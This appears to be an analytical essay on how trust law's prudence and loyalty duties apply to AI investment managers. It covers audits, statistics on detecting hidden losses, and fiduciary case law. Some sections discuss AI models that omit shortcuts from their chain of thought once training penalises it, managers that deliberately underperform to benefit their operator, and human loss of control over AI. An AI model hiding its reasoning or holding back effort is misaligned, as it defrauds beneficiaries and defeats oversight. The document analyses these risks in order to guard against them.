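A manager can respect every limit in the mandate and still invest badly. Suppose the family trust's AI manager puts $500,000 into each of eight shipping companies. No holding exceeds the 5 percent limit, but 40 percent of the trust now depends on one industry. Freight rates collapse and the trust loses $1.5 million. The manager had no conflict of interest, so the beneficiary can complain only about a lack of care. A court would have to decide whether a prudent investor could have bought those shares, but expert witnesses may be unable to assess the manager's reasons.

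### The prudent investor rule

American courts have compared trustees with prudent people since the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided *Harvard College & Massachusetts General Hospital v. Amory* in 1830. A man had left money in trust to support his widow, and the capital was to go to the college and the hospital after her death. The trustees bought shares in manufacturing and insurance companies, the shares fell, and the two institutions sued. The court sided with the trustees. Judge Putnam wrote that trustees should watch how "men of prudence, discretion and intelligence" invest their own money for the long term, considering both the probable income and the safety of the capital.

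Later courts and legislatures were less trusting. Some states listed approved investments, and courts treated second mortgages and new ventures as improper for any trust. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act of 1994 abolished these categories. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Reform the Standard of Fiduciary Prudence* (1995) reprints the act's official comments, which note that the long-term bond, once thought ideal for trusts, turned out to carry serious inflation risk.

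Under section 2 of the act, a court looks at the whole portfolio and at how well it suits the trust. An investment that would be reckless on its own may be sensible as part of the portfolio. A trust that supports an elderly widow of modest means should take less risk than one that is building up capital for a rich young heir.

Section 3 requires the trustee to diversify, unless special circumstances mean that the trust is better off without it. The comments explain why with an example from the Arab oil embargo of 1973, when international oil stocks fell but domestic oil producers and coal companies gained. An investor who owned only the international companies was taking a risk that nobody paid them to take. If a portfolio holds equal amounts of n shares, each with volatility σ, and every pair has correlation ρ, its volatility is

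σₚ = σ √[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

If each share has a volatility of 30 percent, a portfolio of eight companies from different industries with a correlation of 0.3 has a volatility of about 19 percent, compared with about 27 percent for eight shipping companies with a correlation of 0.8. On $4 million, holding only shipping companies raises the loss in a moderately bad year (one standard deviation) from about $750,000 to $1.1 million, with no increase in expected return.

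Section 8 rules out judgment by hindsight. "Trustees are not insurers", according to the comments, so the $1.5 million loss does not show that buying the shares was careless. The beneficiary has a better argument that the portfolio was too concentrated, which anyone could have seen on the day of the purchase. The comments' examples of special circumstances are a heavy tax bill on selling old shares and a family's wish to keep its business, and neither resembles a manager's confidence about freight rates. The beneficiary might therefore win this case without understanding the manager's reasoning. Winning would be far harder if the manager had lost the same amount on thirty unrelated companies.

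### Why courts look at the process

Pennsylvania's statute, *Judgment of fiduciary's decisions*, describes its rules as "standards of conduct and not of outcome or performance". A court applying such a standard mostly examines how the trustee reached the decision. In *Estate of Collins* (California, 1977), the trustees had lent trust money secured by a second mortgage on undeveloped land. They did not get the land appraised and accepted an unaudited financial statement. The court could hold them liable for the losses without deciding what the land should have been worth.

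This works with human trustees because diligence usually improves decisions and leaves evidence that takes time or money to fake. An appraisal costs money, and a memo comparing six funds takes someone an afternoon. An AI manager needs almost no time or money to write a forty-page memo for every trade, and the memo might influence the trade no more than the agents' risk calculations did in Barton and colleagues' study.

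Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, have a similar worry about company boards. The Act requires extensive documentation, and they fear that directors will produce it instead of exercising judgment. They call this "rituals of verification", a phrase borrowed from Michael Power.

Outsiders can still inspect some of an AI manager's process. Section 2 also requires a reasonable effort to verify the relevant facts. An accountant could check whether the manager relied on audited accounts, whether the ships existed, and whether it had noted that the beneficiary needs cash for a house. But the accountant could not check the reasoning that led from those facts to the decision to buy, and the trust is paying for that reasoning.

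### Greater skill raises the standard

The act's comments describe prudence as "relational or comparative". Courts compare amateur trustees with prudent amateurs and professionals with prudent professionals. Under section 2(f), a trustee who has special skills, or who was appointed because they claimed to have them, must use them.

English law reaches much the same position through section 1 of the Trustee Act 2000, which requires trustees to use reasonable care and skill in the circumstances, given any special knowledge they have or hold themselves out as having. Brown, in *Artificial intelligence & Trusts and Trustees*, repeats the textbook example of a solicitor, from whom a court expects more than from an amateur. He asks how the distinction applies to a trustee who uses generative AI, but does not answer.

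*Bartlett v Barclays Bank Trust Co* (1980) shows what the duty of care can require of a professional trustee. The bank was trustee of almost all the shares in a family property company, whose directors moved into speculative development and lost heavily on a site near the Old Bailey. The bank had sought no information beyond what it received as a shareholder. The judge held that a company in the business of running trusts owes a higher duty of care than an ordinary trustee, and that the bank should have kept itself informed and used its control of the shares to intervene.

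An operator that advertises its manager as better than any human has therefore raised the standard by which a court should judge it, at least if the operator acts as trustee. If it acts instead as the trustee's agent, the American act requires it to take reasonable care to comply with the terms of the delegation, so a careful trustee would write the higher standard into those terms. These rules set no upper limit on the standard, but no human witness could tell a court what such skill requires.

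### Three yardsticks for a superhuman manager

A court could ask what a prudent human professional would have done. The beneficiary could then prove a breach with an ordinary expert witness, who would testify, for example, that 40 percent in shipping is too much. However, this standard would excuse a manager that could beat the index fund by $200,000 a year but made only enough effort to beat it by $20,000, since many professionals do not beat the fund at all. It would also make a well-judged purchase that no professional would have dared to make look like a breach if the purchase lost money through bad luck. Operators who feared lawsuits might train their managers to copy the average professional, and clients would then get ordinary investing even though they were paying for superhuman skill.

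Another possibility is to compare the manager with similar AI systems. This fits the standard in the comments, under which a prudent trustee behaves as "other trustees similarly situated would behave". An expert could give ten comparable managers the same mandate and information and see what each one buys. If nine of them put less than a tenth of the portfolio into shipping, the operator would need to explain why its manager put in more.

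To run that test, the beneficiary would need the operator's records of the information its manager had, as well as an expert who can operate the other systems. Models trained after the freight collapse may have learned about it in training, so the expert would need versions whose training ended before the purchase. Their developers may have withdrawn those versions by the time of the trial. The result could still mislead, because ten managers built on one underlying model may all make the same mistake, and a manager that disagrees with the others may be more capable than they are.

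The third yardstick is the manager's own best effort, which is close to what section 2(f) already requires. Its advantage is that nobody has to be as able as the manager to apply it. Suppose the operator's logs record an hour of computing time per decision for its largest clients and a minute for the family trust. The beneficiary could use the logs to prove unequal effort without understanding any of the decisions. An expert could also rerun the same version of the manager on the same information with more time, and see whether it still bought the shipping shares.

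Repeating a decision would not expose a manager that always held back, because it would hold back the second time too. Normally only the operator or the developer can repeat a decision, so a beneficiary would need a court order or a regulator's help.

I expect courts to start by comparing the AI with a human professional, because they already know how to do that, and to treat the human standard as a minimum for diversification, checking facts and fitting the portfolio to the beneficiary. Comparison with other AIs is a better test of the investment choices, but few beneficiaries could afford it. The trustee can make both AI-based tests more practical by requiring the operator to keep the exact version, settings and inputs used for each decision for as long as the beneficiary can sue.

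### The right not to give reasons

English law has long let trustees make some decisions without explaining them. In 1851 Lord Truro held that a court could examine the reasons trustees gave, but would not oblige them to give any. The leading modern case is *In re Londonderry's Settlement; Peat v Lady Walsh* (1964). The settlor's daughter was unhappy with how the trustees had decided to share out the fund and asked to see the documents behind their decisions. The Court of Appeal held that trustees exercising a discretion need not disclose their reasons, and that she had no right to inspect the papers about their meetings. In *Wilson v Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc* (1995), a judge applied the principle to pension trustees who had decided how much to transfer for a group of employees. He thought it sensible to give trustees such a discretion in the hope of avoiding disputes.

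An operator could cite these cases to argue that trust law has never required readable reasoning. The argument has some force, but the cases are mainly about how trustees divide property among beneficiaries. A trustee who gives one daughter more than another may have relied on confidential facts about illness or debt, and publishing them could split the family. A manager's choice between two bonds raises no such concern. The English trustees also had reasons that they could have stated. If a beneficiary had evidence of bad faith, a court could question the trustees in the witness box. Questioning would achieve much less with a manager whose answers nobody could evaluate.

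Trustees' right to withhold their reasons also has limits. Beneficiaries may see the trust's accounts, including its investment policy. In the Australian case *Hartigan Nominees Pty Ltd v Rydge* (1992), one judge thought trustees generally cannot withhold the material on which they based a decision, unless it reveals their reasoning. According to Moffett (2018), the later English case *Lewis v Tamplin* qualified the *Londonderry* principle.

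So the precedent only partly helps an AI manager. It suggests that a court can accept an unexplained choice as long as the trustee can account for every dollar. The family trust would need a full list of trades, prices, fees and holdings, and the data the manager used, even if nobody can explain why it sold one share and kept another.

### What the manager writes about its reasons

Many AI models write out part of their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares it to the working that people jot down for a hard maths problem. The chain of thought is an incomplete record of what happens inside the model, but it is better evidence than an explanation written for the client afterwards, because the model uses it to reach its answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at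 OpenAI, reports that reading the chain of thought has proved effective for detecting misbehaviour, but warns that changes in training or further scaling could make this less effective.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less complete record of what it did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the scoring system penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model failed to mention 11.2 percent of the shortcuts it took to get a higher score at the start of the run, and 36.4 percent by the end. Words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent, while signs of cheating in the answers became 26 percent more frequent. In a comparable run where the scoring system had no access to the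 reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate, so the penalty probably caused the rise in omissions.

Lawsuits could create the same pressure. If beneficiaries win cases by finding damaging sentences in a manager's notes, operators will want managers that do not write such sentences. The easiest way to get such a manager is to penalise those sentences in training, and the Google result suggests that the manager would then stop writing them without becoming more careful. A trustee should therefore ask both the operator and the developer to promise in the contract not to penalise what the manager writes in its reasoning.

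Other experiments are more encouraging. Dhoot gave 11 models questions with hints about the answers. The models often used simple hints without mentioning them, but rarely did so when using the hint required real computation, apparently because they had to do that work in writing. Because choosing a portfolio is hard, much of a manager's analysis should appear in its notes. But a habit of favouring the operator's funds is more like a simple hint, since the manager can follow it without any calculation.

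This reassurance may also weaken as models improve. Kahn's September 2026 article, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, describes recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do part of its reasoning without putting it into words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning stayed legible, and several critics were more worried that competitors would take it further. A more capable model may also have more control over what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not exist yet.

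A court should therefore treat the notes much as it treats a human witness's diary. An entry that admits a shortcut is strong evidence of carelessness, but notes that admit none are weak evidence of care, because at the final rate in Google's run, someone who read every word would still have missed 36 of every 100 shortcuts.

### Human judgment as a condition of deference

Under the business judgment rule, a court will not replace company directors' decision with its own if they acted in good faith, with reasonable care and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Montagnani and Passador argue that this protection makes sense only if the directors made the decision themselves. In their view, a board that uses an AI's forecast to inform its own judgment still deserves deference, but one that adopts whatever the AI recommends has abdicated. They would look for records of the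 board's deliberations, a procedure for dealing with strange outputs, and notes of when directors disagreed with the system.

Trustees do not get the same protection for their investments, since a court asks directly whether they were prudent. Trust law also objects to trustees who approve decisions without considering them. Studer (2016) describes *Turner v Turner*, in which a farmer made family friends the trustees of a settlement he did not understand. The friends never realised they had any responsibility beyond doing as he asked, and the court set aside the documents they had signed. A trustee who approves every trade an AI proposes without reading any of them behaves much like those friends.

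Requiring the trustee to think about each trade, the obvious remedy, may cost the beneficiary money. Suppose the manager is right about 60 percent of its trades and the trustee, judging independently, is right about 52 percent. They disagree on roughly half of the trades. If the trustee overrules the manager in half of those disagreements, chosen more or less at random, the share of correct decisions falls from 60 to 56 percent.

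*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do worse than the better one when that was the AI, and to do better when it was the human. Most of the AI systems were much weaker than today's, and few of the tasks involved investing, but as AI becomes more capable relative to people, combinations that do worse than the AI alone should become more common.

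Montagnani and Passador are right that nobody should get credit for judgment they did not exercise, but that doesn't require a human to judge every trade. The trustee of the family trust can exercise real judgment in deciding whether to delegate, which operator to hire, how much the trust can afford to lose and when to stop. A court can follow those decisions, and the trustee may well know more about the beneficiary's needs than the manager does. A trustee who overrules a purchase because the house money must stay in cash adds relevant information, but overruling one because the company's name is unfamiliar probably makes the decision less reliable.

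### Whether prudence could require an AI manager

In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges up the American coast ran into a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed forecasts that would have sent them into shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) Judge Learned Hand held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

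A beneficiary might one day make the same argument against a trustee who stayed with the index fund. Montagnani and Passador expect a similar argument against company boards, which could breach their duty of care by failing to use AI once it has become standard for analysing risk. Under Hand's reasoning, the beneficiary would not have to wait for other trustees to adopt AI.

The argument would fail in late 2026. A radio was cheap, and its value to a captain was easy to demonstrate. An AI manager has to earn back its fee and the agency costs, and a trustee has little reason to expect that from the live trading records so far. Section 7 of the prudent investor act allows only costs that are reasonable for the trust, and according to the comments, "wasting beneficiaries' money is imprudent". The argument would be stronger if AI managers from several operators had beaten index funds for years,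 after all costs and through at least one crash. Even then, a court would have to allow for the risk that an AI manager favours the company that made it, which Hand could ignore when he considered radios.

The duty is likely to arise sooner for work that people can check. A program that reads the trust's statements each month and warns that eight holdings are all shipping companies would cost very little, and the trustee could confirm the warning in a few minutes. A trustee who went without the program and lost $1.5 million as a result would struggle to offer a better defense than the tug owners did.

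## Checking the manager by its results

The trustee has to review the AI manager's work even if nobody sues. A trustee who can't understand the manager's reasons can still check the portfolio's returns and the records of what the manager did with the money. Returns are the natural place to start, because the trustee can compare them with an index fund's.

### How many years a hidden loss takes to show

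Suppose the manager would match the index if it were faithful, but costs the family trust 1 percent a year, or $100,000, by trading at poor prices or favouring other clients. The trustee cannot simply look for a 1 percent shortfall, because luck moves the result by much more than that in most years. Investors measure this variation by tracking error, the yearly standard deviation of the difference between a portfolio's return and its benchmark's. With a tracking error of 5 percent, the trust could finish $500,000 ahead of or behind the index in a fairly ordinary year.

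Luck tends to cancel out over time. If the tracking error is τ and each year's luck is independent of the last, the average difference over n years has a standard error of τ/√n. The trustee can reasonably rule out luck once the average yearly loss, d, is z times as large as that standard error. Setting d = zτ/√n and solving for n gives

n = (zτ / d)²

The usual value of z is 1.96, because luck alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only 5 percent of the time. The table shows how many years of returns are needed to detect a loss of 1 percent a year.

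| Tracking error | Years for an even chance of detection | Years for an 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 96 | 196 |
| 2 percent | 15 | 31 |
| 0.5 percent | 1 | 2 |

The middle column gives only an even chance because the measured average is as likely to fall below the true loss as above it. An 80 percent chance requires a true loss of 2.80 standard errors instead of 1.96, which roughly doubles the wait.

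Checking more often does not help. With monthly returns, the trustee has twelve times as many observations, but each month's loss is a twelfth of the year's, while the noise shrinks only by a factor of the square root of twelve. The larger number of observations exactly offsets the lower ratio of loss to noise in each one.

A trustee can dismiss a manager on weaker evidence than this. Lowering z to 0.84 cuts the wait at 5 percent tracking error from 96 years to about 18. But one faithful manager in five would then fail the test by chance, and the trustee would still miss half of the unfaithful ones.

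The mandate can shorten the wait by keeping the portfolio close to the index, but that also limits the gains from skill. Under the narrow mandate in the earlier example, the manager had to beat the index by $75,000 a year to cover its costs. That is 1.5 times the portfolio's tracking error of 0.5 percent, and a human manager who sustained a ratio of one would be exceptional.

Funds can also build good records by luck. *The fair reward problem* (2019) cites an analysis by Barras and colleagues, who estimated that 75.4 percent of investment funds had just enough skill to cover their costs, 24 percent had too little, and 0.6 percent were truly skilled. Out of 1,000 funds, about 19 of the 754 that only cover their costs would pass by luck when tested for beating the index. If the records are long enough to give the 6 skilled funds an even chance of passing, about 3 of them would pass too. A trustee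 who hired one of these 22 funds would have about a one in seven chance of getting a skilled one. The share of skilled AI managers could be much higher, but nobody can yet estimate it from long records.

### A good record built on hidden risk

The formula also assumes that past returns show how much the portfolio can vary. In 2010 Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed how an unskilled manager can violate that assumption and copy a skilled manager's record.

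The manager holds the index fund and adds a bet. It sells a contract that pays the buyer only if some rare event happens, and it pledges the whole portfolio as security. In a normal year the buyer's payment adds 4 percent to the portfolio. In a year when the event happens, the trust loses everything. If the chance of a normal year is 1/1.04, or about 96 percent, the bet is fair, since 1.04 × (1/1.04) = 1, and on average the trust gains nothing. The chance that the manager gets through five years without a disaster is

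(1/1.04)⁵ ≈ 0.82

After five years, about 82 out of 100 managers who did this would have beaten the index by 4 percentage points every year, and the other 18 would have lost all their clients' money. The chance of going ten years without such a loss is 68 percent. The operator collects its fee in the meantime. If it also charged a fifth of any gain over the index, it would earn an extra $80,000 from the family trust in the first year.

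The 82 surviving records would look better than an honest manager's record. Their yearly gain never varies, so the measured tracking error is zero, and two or three years would count as proof of skill under the formula. According to *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, strategies that earn steady gains but suffer very rare, large losses are especially well suited to disguising luck as skill.

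Judging managers by rank can encourage them to take too much risk. *Benchmarking M6 Competitors* (2024), an analysis of a forecasting and investment contest, cites work by Dijk and colleagues on how rankings affect people's choices. Those who are behind may take excessive risks to catch up, and those ahead may take tail risks (risks of rare, very large losses) to protect their place. Ordinary asset managers have less reason to take such risks, because after a disaster they would lose clients and might be sued. These consequences deter an operator only if it expects to still be in business when the disaster happens.

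A simulated record is a poor guide to risk as well as to return. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) compared five risk measures over the 12 months before and after investment strategies went live. Depending on the measure, 49 to 59 percent of the strategies looked riskier after launch, most often on measures of large losses. About half would look riskier by chance alone, so the effect is modest, but it suggests that investors who use simulated risk to decide how much to hold will tend to hold too much.

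The family trust's mandate bans options and borrowing, which blocks the simplest version of Foster and Young's bet. Such restrictions matter even when the operator's pay depends on performance. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* finds them essential because a manager can otherwise make trades that undo the incentives in its fee.

A manager can still take tail risk with permitted assets. It could buy bonds from 20 companies that are in different industries but depend on the same supplier, and earn a little extra interest on each bond until the supplier failed. No bond would exceed the 5 percent limit. Since the holdings are visible, an analyst could calculate what the trust would lose if the supplier failed, but would have to think of that possibility first. A very capable manager might rely on a connection that no human analyst would think to test.

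### A manager that holds back

A very skilled manager can look good without doing its best or taking the hidden risks that an unskilled manager would need. Suppose the index returns 7 percent in a year when the AI manager could have earned 12 percent, and the manager delivers 9. Before fees, a $10 million trust would finish the year $200,000 ahead of the index, and the trustee would have good reason to be pleased. The further $300,000 that the manager could have earned would not be recorded anywhere as a loss.

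The money may have gone to the operator. If the manager finds an underpriced small company and can buy only $1 million of its shares without raising the price, it might buy them for the operator's account and give the trust its next-best investment. Economists call such a gain an agency rent, which is what an agent gains beyond its necessary pay because the owner cannot see everything it knows and does. The operator may also have saved money by using less computing time, or training may have made the manager cautious in a way that benefits nobody.

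The trustee would still have been right to hire this manager. In the terms used for the earlier hurdle, a perfectly faithful manager would have gained $500,000 over the index. Subtracting $80,000 for the extra fee, monitoring and bonding, and $300,000 for the residual loss, leaves the trust $120,000 better off than in the index fund. Returns can therefore help the trustee decide whether to keep the manager, but they cannot show that it is loyal. A manager that keeps $300,000 a year of the beneficiary's gains for its operator seriously breaches its duty, even if the trustee is pleased.

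A more capable manager can hold back more of the return it could earn without falling below the index. If the index earns 7 percent, a human who could earn 8 but holds back 3 points would fall below it, and after enough years somebody would notice. A manager able to earn 12 percent can hold back almost 5 points and still match the index.

Performance fees do little to stop an operator from keeping investment opportunities for itself. If the operator receives a fifth of any gain over the index, delivering an extra $300,000 would earn it $60,000, but keeping the opportunity for itself earns it the full $300,000. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* finds that a manager paid relative to a benchmark will understate what it knows if it can, unless the contract adds further incentives to take risk. A trustee who raises the target after every good year makes the problem worse by giving the operator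 a reason to avoid very good years.

### Comparing managers with each other

An analyst can judge a manager's record without comparing it with those of rival managers by generating thousands of random portfolios that fit the same mandate and counting how many the manager beat. *Randomized Control in Performance Analysis and Empirical Asset Pricing* (2024) applied this method to 26 strategies for choosing shares from the S&P 500, one for each letter of the alphabet. The strategies' results were consistent with chance. Most of the random portfolios also beat the S&P 500, so many arbitrary selections would have looked skilful when compared with the index.

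Random portfolios are a good way to expose a manager with no skill, but a manager that could earn 12 percent and delivers only 9 might still beat nearly all of them. The trustee needs to compare the manager with others of similar ability to find out what it could have earned if it had been faithful.

Even that comparison is slow. If every manager's portfolio has volatility σ and each pair has correlation ρ, the yearly standard deviation of the difference between one manager and the average of k rivals is

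σ √[(1 − ρ)(1 + 1/k)]

In the M6 analysis, simulated portfolios that could buy assets but not bet against them had an average correlation of 0.87. With that correlation, a volatility of 15 percent and ten rivals, the yearly difference between the manager's return and the rivals' average has a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points. If the rivals each averaged 12 percent a year and the trust's manager averaged 9, the trustee would need about 14 years of returns for an even chance of detecting the gap.

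Competition would give operators only a weak incentive to be the first to stop holding back. A manager that reliably delivered more would attract clients, but the same noise in returns would make it hard for clients to identify one. If ten managers delivered 9 percent and an eleventh delivered 11, clients would need about 31 years of returns for an even chance of telling that the eleventh was better.

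The comparison fails if the rivals share a model. Ten operators might sell services under different names, all built on one developer's model. If that model learned in training to perform below its ability, all ten would deliver about 9 percent, and the trustee would conclude that 9 percent was the best anyone could do. This could happen without the operators agreeing on anything or even knowing about the tendency.

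A trustee should ask each operator which developer trained its model and include managers built on different models in the comparison. To look for signs that two managers share a model, the trustee can subtract the index's return from each manager's and see whether the remainders still move together. Raw returns are less informative because even portfolios chosen at random move closely together. Even different models may hold back for similar reasons, so agreement between them is only limited evidence that a manager is doing its best.

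### How failures at opaque managers came to light

Investors have relied before on managers they could not understand. The failures at Bernard Madoff's firm, AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma are well documented, and in each case the people running the firm could have explained what had gone wrong.

Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones, while his clients believed he was trading shares and options for them. The SEC's inspector general found that between June 1992 and December 2008 the agency received six substantive complaints that should have led it to question whether Madoff was trading at all (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). The SEC received several versions of one complaint, and the 2005 version, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs. Madoff's returns were far too consistent, and he claimed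 to trade more options than seemed possible.

These outsiders inferred the fraud from the returns and from public information about the markets. The SEC, which had the power to confirm it, conducted two investigations and three examinations without verifying the trades with an independent third party. In 1992 its staff wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which keeps central records of who holds American securities, but they got them from Madoff rather than from the company. In a later examination, staff drafted a letter requesting trade data from the brokers' regulatory body but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. In another, a financial institution that Madoff had named replied that his account showed no activity for the period, and nobody followed up.

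When the SEC questioned Madoff in 2006, he gave it his account number at the Depository Trust Company and expected to be exposed within days. "I thought it was the end, game over," he said later, according to the ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*. The SEC didn't check his trades, and the fraud, which the article put at $65 billion, continued until he confessed in December 2008.

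AXA Rosenberg is a closer comparison with an AI manager because its computer model made investment decisions largely without human involvement. One part of the model estimated risks, such as holding too much in one industry, and another used those estimates to build each portfolio. Some estimates were decimals and others were percentages, and because of a coding error the program did not convert them to the same scale. The model therefore gave far too little weight to risks that many shares have in common.

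According to the SEC's *Corrected Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011), the faulty version went into use in April 2007. The firm's simulations had not detected the error, and nobody independent had checked the programmers' work. An employee found the error in June 2009 when he compared a new version of the risk model with the existing one and got unexpected results. A senior official told the staff who knew about the error to keep quiet and not to fix it yet. The SEC (2011) later identified him as Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder.

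Clients noticed that their portfolios were doing badly and held too much in some industries. Their complaints led a separate team in London to test the model, and by August 2009 that team was close to finding the error. In July, the firm had told one client that market volatility explained the poor results, an explanation the client could hardly disprove from a few years of returns. The chief executive heard about the error in November, but the firm did not tell clients until April 2010, three years after the faulty version went into use.

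The error affected 608 of the firm's 1,421 portfolios and cost them $216.8 million, an average of about $357,000 each. The firm repaid the losses, paid a $25 million penalty, and later agreed to pay another $65 million to settle a lawsuit, according to Insurance Journal's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million* (2011). The SEC (2012) said its enforcement actions in the case were the first over errors in a quantitative investment model, and that a former executive's inside knowledge made its investigation quick and effective.

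At Two Sigma, an investment firm in New York, the problem was that staff could change the models. According to the SEC (2025), employees knew of weaknesses in some of its models by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. Before then, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC also found that the firm had made departing employees state that they had never filed a complaint with a government agency, which could discourage the people most likely to report a faulty model.

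The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that the employee, Jian Wu, secretly altered his models to copy the forecasts of other Two Sigma models, then presented their forecasts as unique. He allegedly made the changes from November 2021 to August 2023. Prosecutors allege that he also tested his models on misleading data and received about $23 million in pay for one year as a result. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* (2025), Two Sigma uncovered the scheme itself, and Wu then made further changes to hide what he had done.

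If the allegations are true, an expert firm with full access to its own code took almost two years to discover that models it was comparing were copies of one another. A trustee who compares rival AI managers without seeing any code could easily make the same mistake.

Returns gave people reason to suspect Madoff and AXA Rosenberg, but did not prove what was wrong in either case. Madoff confessed, an AXA Rosenberg employee found the coding error, and Two Sigma discovered the changes to its own models. Other failures may have gone undetected, so these cases probably make detection look easier than it is.

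Insiders may discover problems less often when the manager is an AI. The AXA Rosenberg employee traced unexpected results to a mismatch between decimals and percentages, which he recognised immediately. An AI manager's bias might not correspond to any line of code a person could read. An operator that uses AI for most of its work would also employ fewer people who might notice a problem and report it.

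### What an auditor can check without understanding the strategy

An accountant who knows little about investing could have exposed Madoff by asking the right institution whether the securities existed. The same kind of check works on a superhuman manager, as long as the records come from someone neither the manager nor the operator controls.

| What the auditor checks | Where the evidence comes from | What remains unknown |
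|---|---|---|
| Custody: the trust owns what the statement lists | The custodian, which the auditor asks directly | Whether the investments were worth buying |
| Trades: they happened, within the mandate and near the market price | Brokers' confirmations and public price records | Whether better trades were available |
| Fees: the operator took what the contract allows | The contract, the custodian's payments and the operator's accounts | Whether the operator benefited in ways that left no payment |
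| Valuations: the stated prices are right | Public closing prices | Whether a rare event could make many holdings fall together |

Valuations are harder to check if the trust owns assets without a public price. A private company might be worth $400,000 or $600,000 depending on assumptions about its future, and an auditor would have to rely on a valuer's judgment.

Trading records can reveal some losses much faster than returns can. In the earlier example, trading at prices 0.2 percent worse than necessary cost the trust $40,000 a year, or 0.4 percent. At a tracking error of 5 percent, the trustee would need about 600 years of returns for an even chance of noticing it. Suppose instead that an auditor compares the price of each trade with the market's average price that day, and that the difference varies by luck with a standard deviation of 1 percent. The same formula, with trades in place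 of years, gives

n = (1.96 × 1 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 trades

A manager making 1,000 trades a year would make that many in about five weeks. The auditor would actually need more trades, because those made on the same day often share the same luck, but should still have an answer within months. The method works by comparing each trade with a fair price, so it doesn't cover good investments that the manager chose not to make for the trust.

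An auditor with access to the operator's other accounts can also look for favouritism. Two accounts with the same manager and the same mandate should hold nearly the same investments, so the difference between their returns might have a standard deviation of only 0.5 percent. If the operator's favourite clients earned 1 percent a year more than the trust, the auditor would have an even chance of detecting the gap within a year. The trustee would need to secure this access in the contract, probably through an auditor who keeps the other clients' names confidential.

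The most useful account to inspect may be the operator's own. If the operator trades for itself with the same AI, it has every reason to let the AI do its best there. Suppose the operator's account follows a similar mandate and earns 12 percent a year while the trust earns 9, and the annual difference has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Comparing the two accounts would have an even chance of detecting the gap in less than two years, whereas comparing the trust with ten rivals would take 14 years. An operator could avoid the check by trading through another company or under a very different mandate, so the contract should require it to disclose every account in which it or its affiliates use the model. The check would not help if the AI also held back on the operator's account.

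## How monitoring costs grow with the capability gap

An auditor needs time to compare trade prices and inspect the operator's own account, and the trust has to pay for that time. If a more capable manager is harder to check, the owner must spend more on checking, accept larger hidden losses, or both. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether these costs could rise so fast that an owner would be better off with a less capable manager.

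### The dispute over smarter agents

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals and people slowly lose control of them. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson read this as a prediction that agency rents would grow until people were worse off than before. He thought it more plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Suppose a manager beats the index by $200,000 a year and keeps $60,000 of that for its operator. On Hanson's view, a manager twice as good would beat the index by $400,000 and keep $120,000, so the beneficiary's gain would also double, from $140,000 to $280,000.

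Hanson also pointed out that intelligence is not among the many things economists have found to make agents harder to manage. Agency problems get worse when agents can hide more information, results are noisy, agents are hard to replace, or agents can easily coordinate. Economic models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, yet they still tend to predict modest rents. He asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, choosing advisers, and suspected that the child would do better with abler ones.

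Hanson's claim about intelligence holds "all else equal", which is a large qualification. A superhuman manager has more information that the trustee cannot see, may be hard to replace, and may run as thousands of copies that could coordinate easily. Hanson lists each of these as a factor that makes agency problems harder.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI researcher, replied that the economic literature mostly covers relationships in which courts or competitors punish serious betrayal. Some betrayals in politics have been worse. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector, the future Richard III, deposed him, and Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Advisers have deposed plenty of adult monarchs too, so these cases don't show that the gap in ability was to blame. But that doesn't undermine Armstrong's main point, which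 is that Hanson's child is safe only if somebody can detect and punish a disloyal adviser. Armstrong did not think people could count on institutions to do that with very capable AIs.

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the literature and consulted several economists who study contracts, but found only two papers in which the principal was the less rational party. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, so they cannot describe an agent that thinks of something the principal never considered. Because hardly anyone had modelled the problem, the lack of evidence against smarter agents means little.

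Hanson replied that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists would have had good reason to model this unawareness if it mattered much. He also complained that people can dismiss any theory by saying its assumptions are unproven. He thought the burden of argument still lay with those who think AI is radically different.

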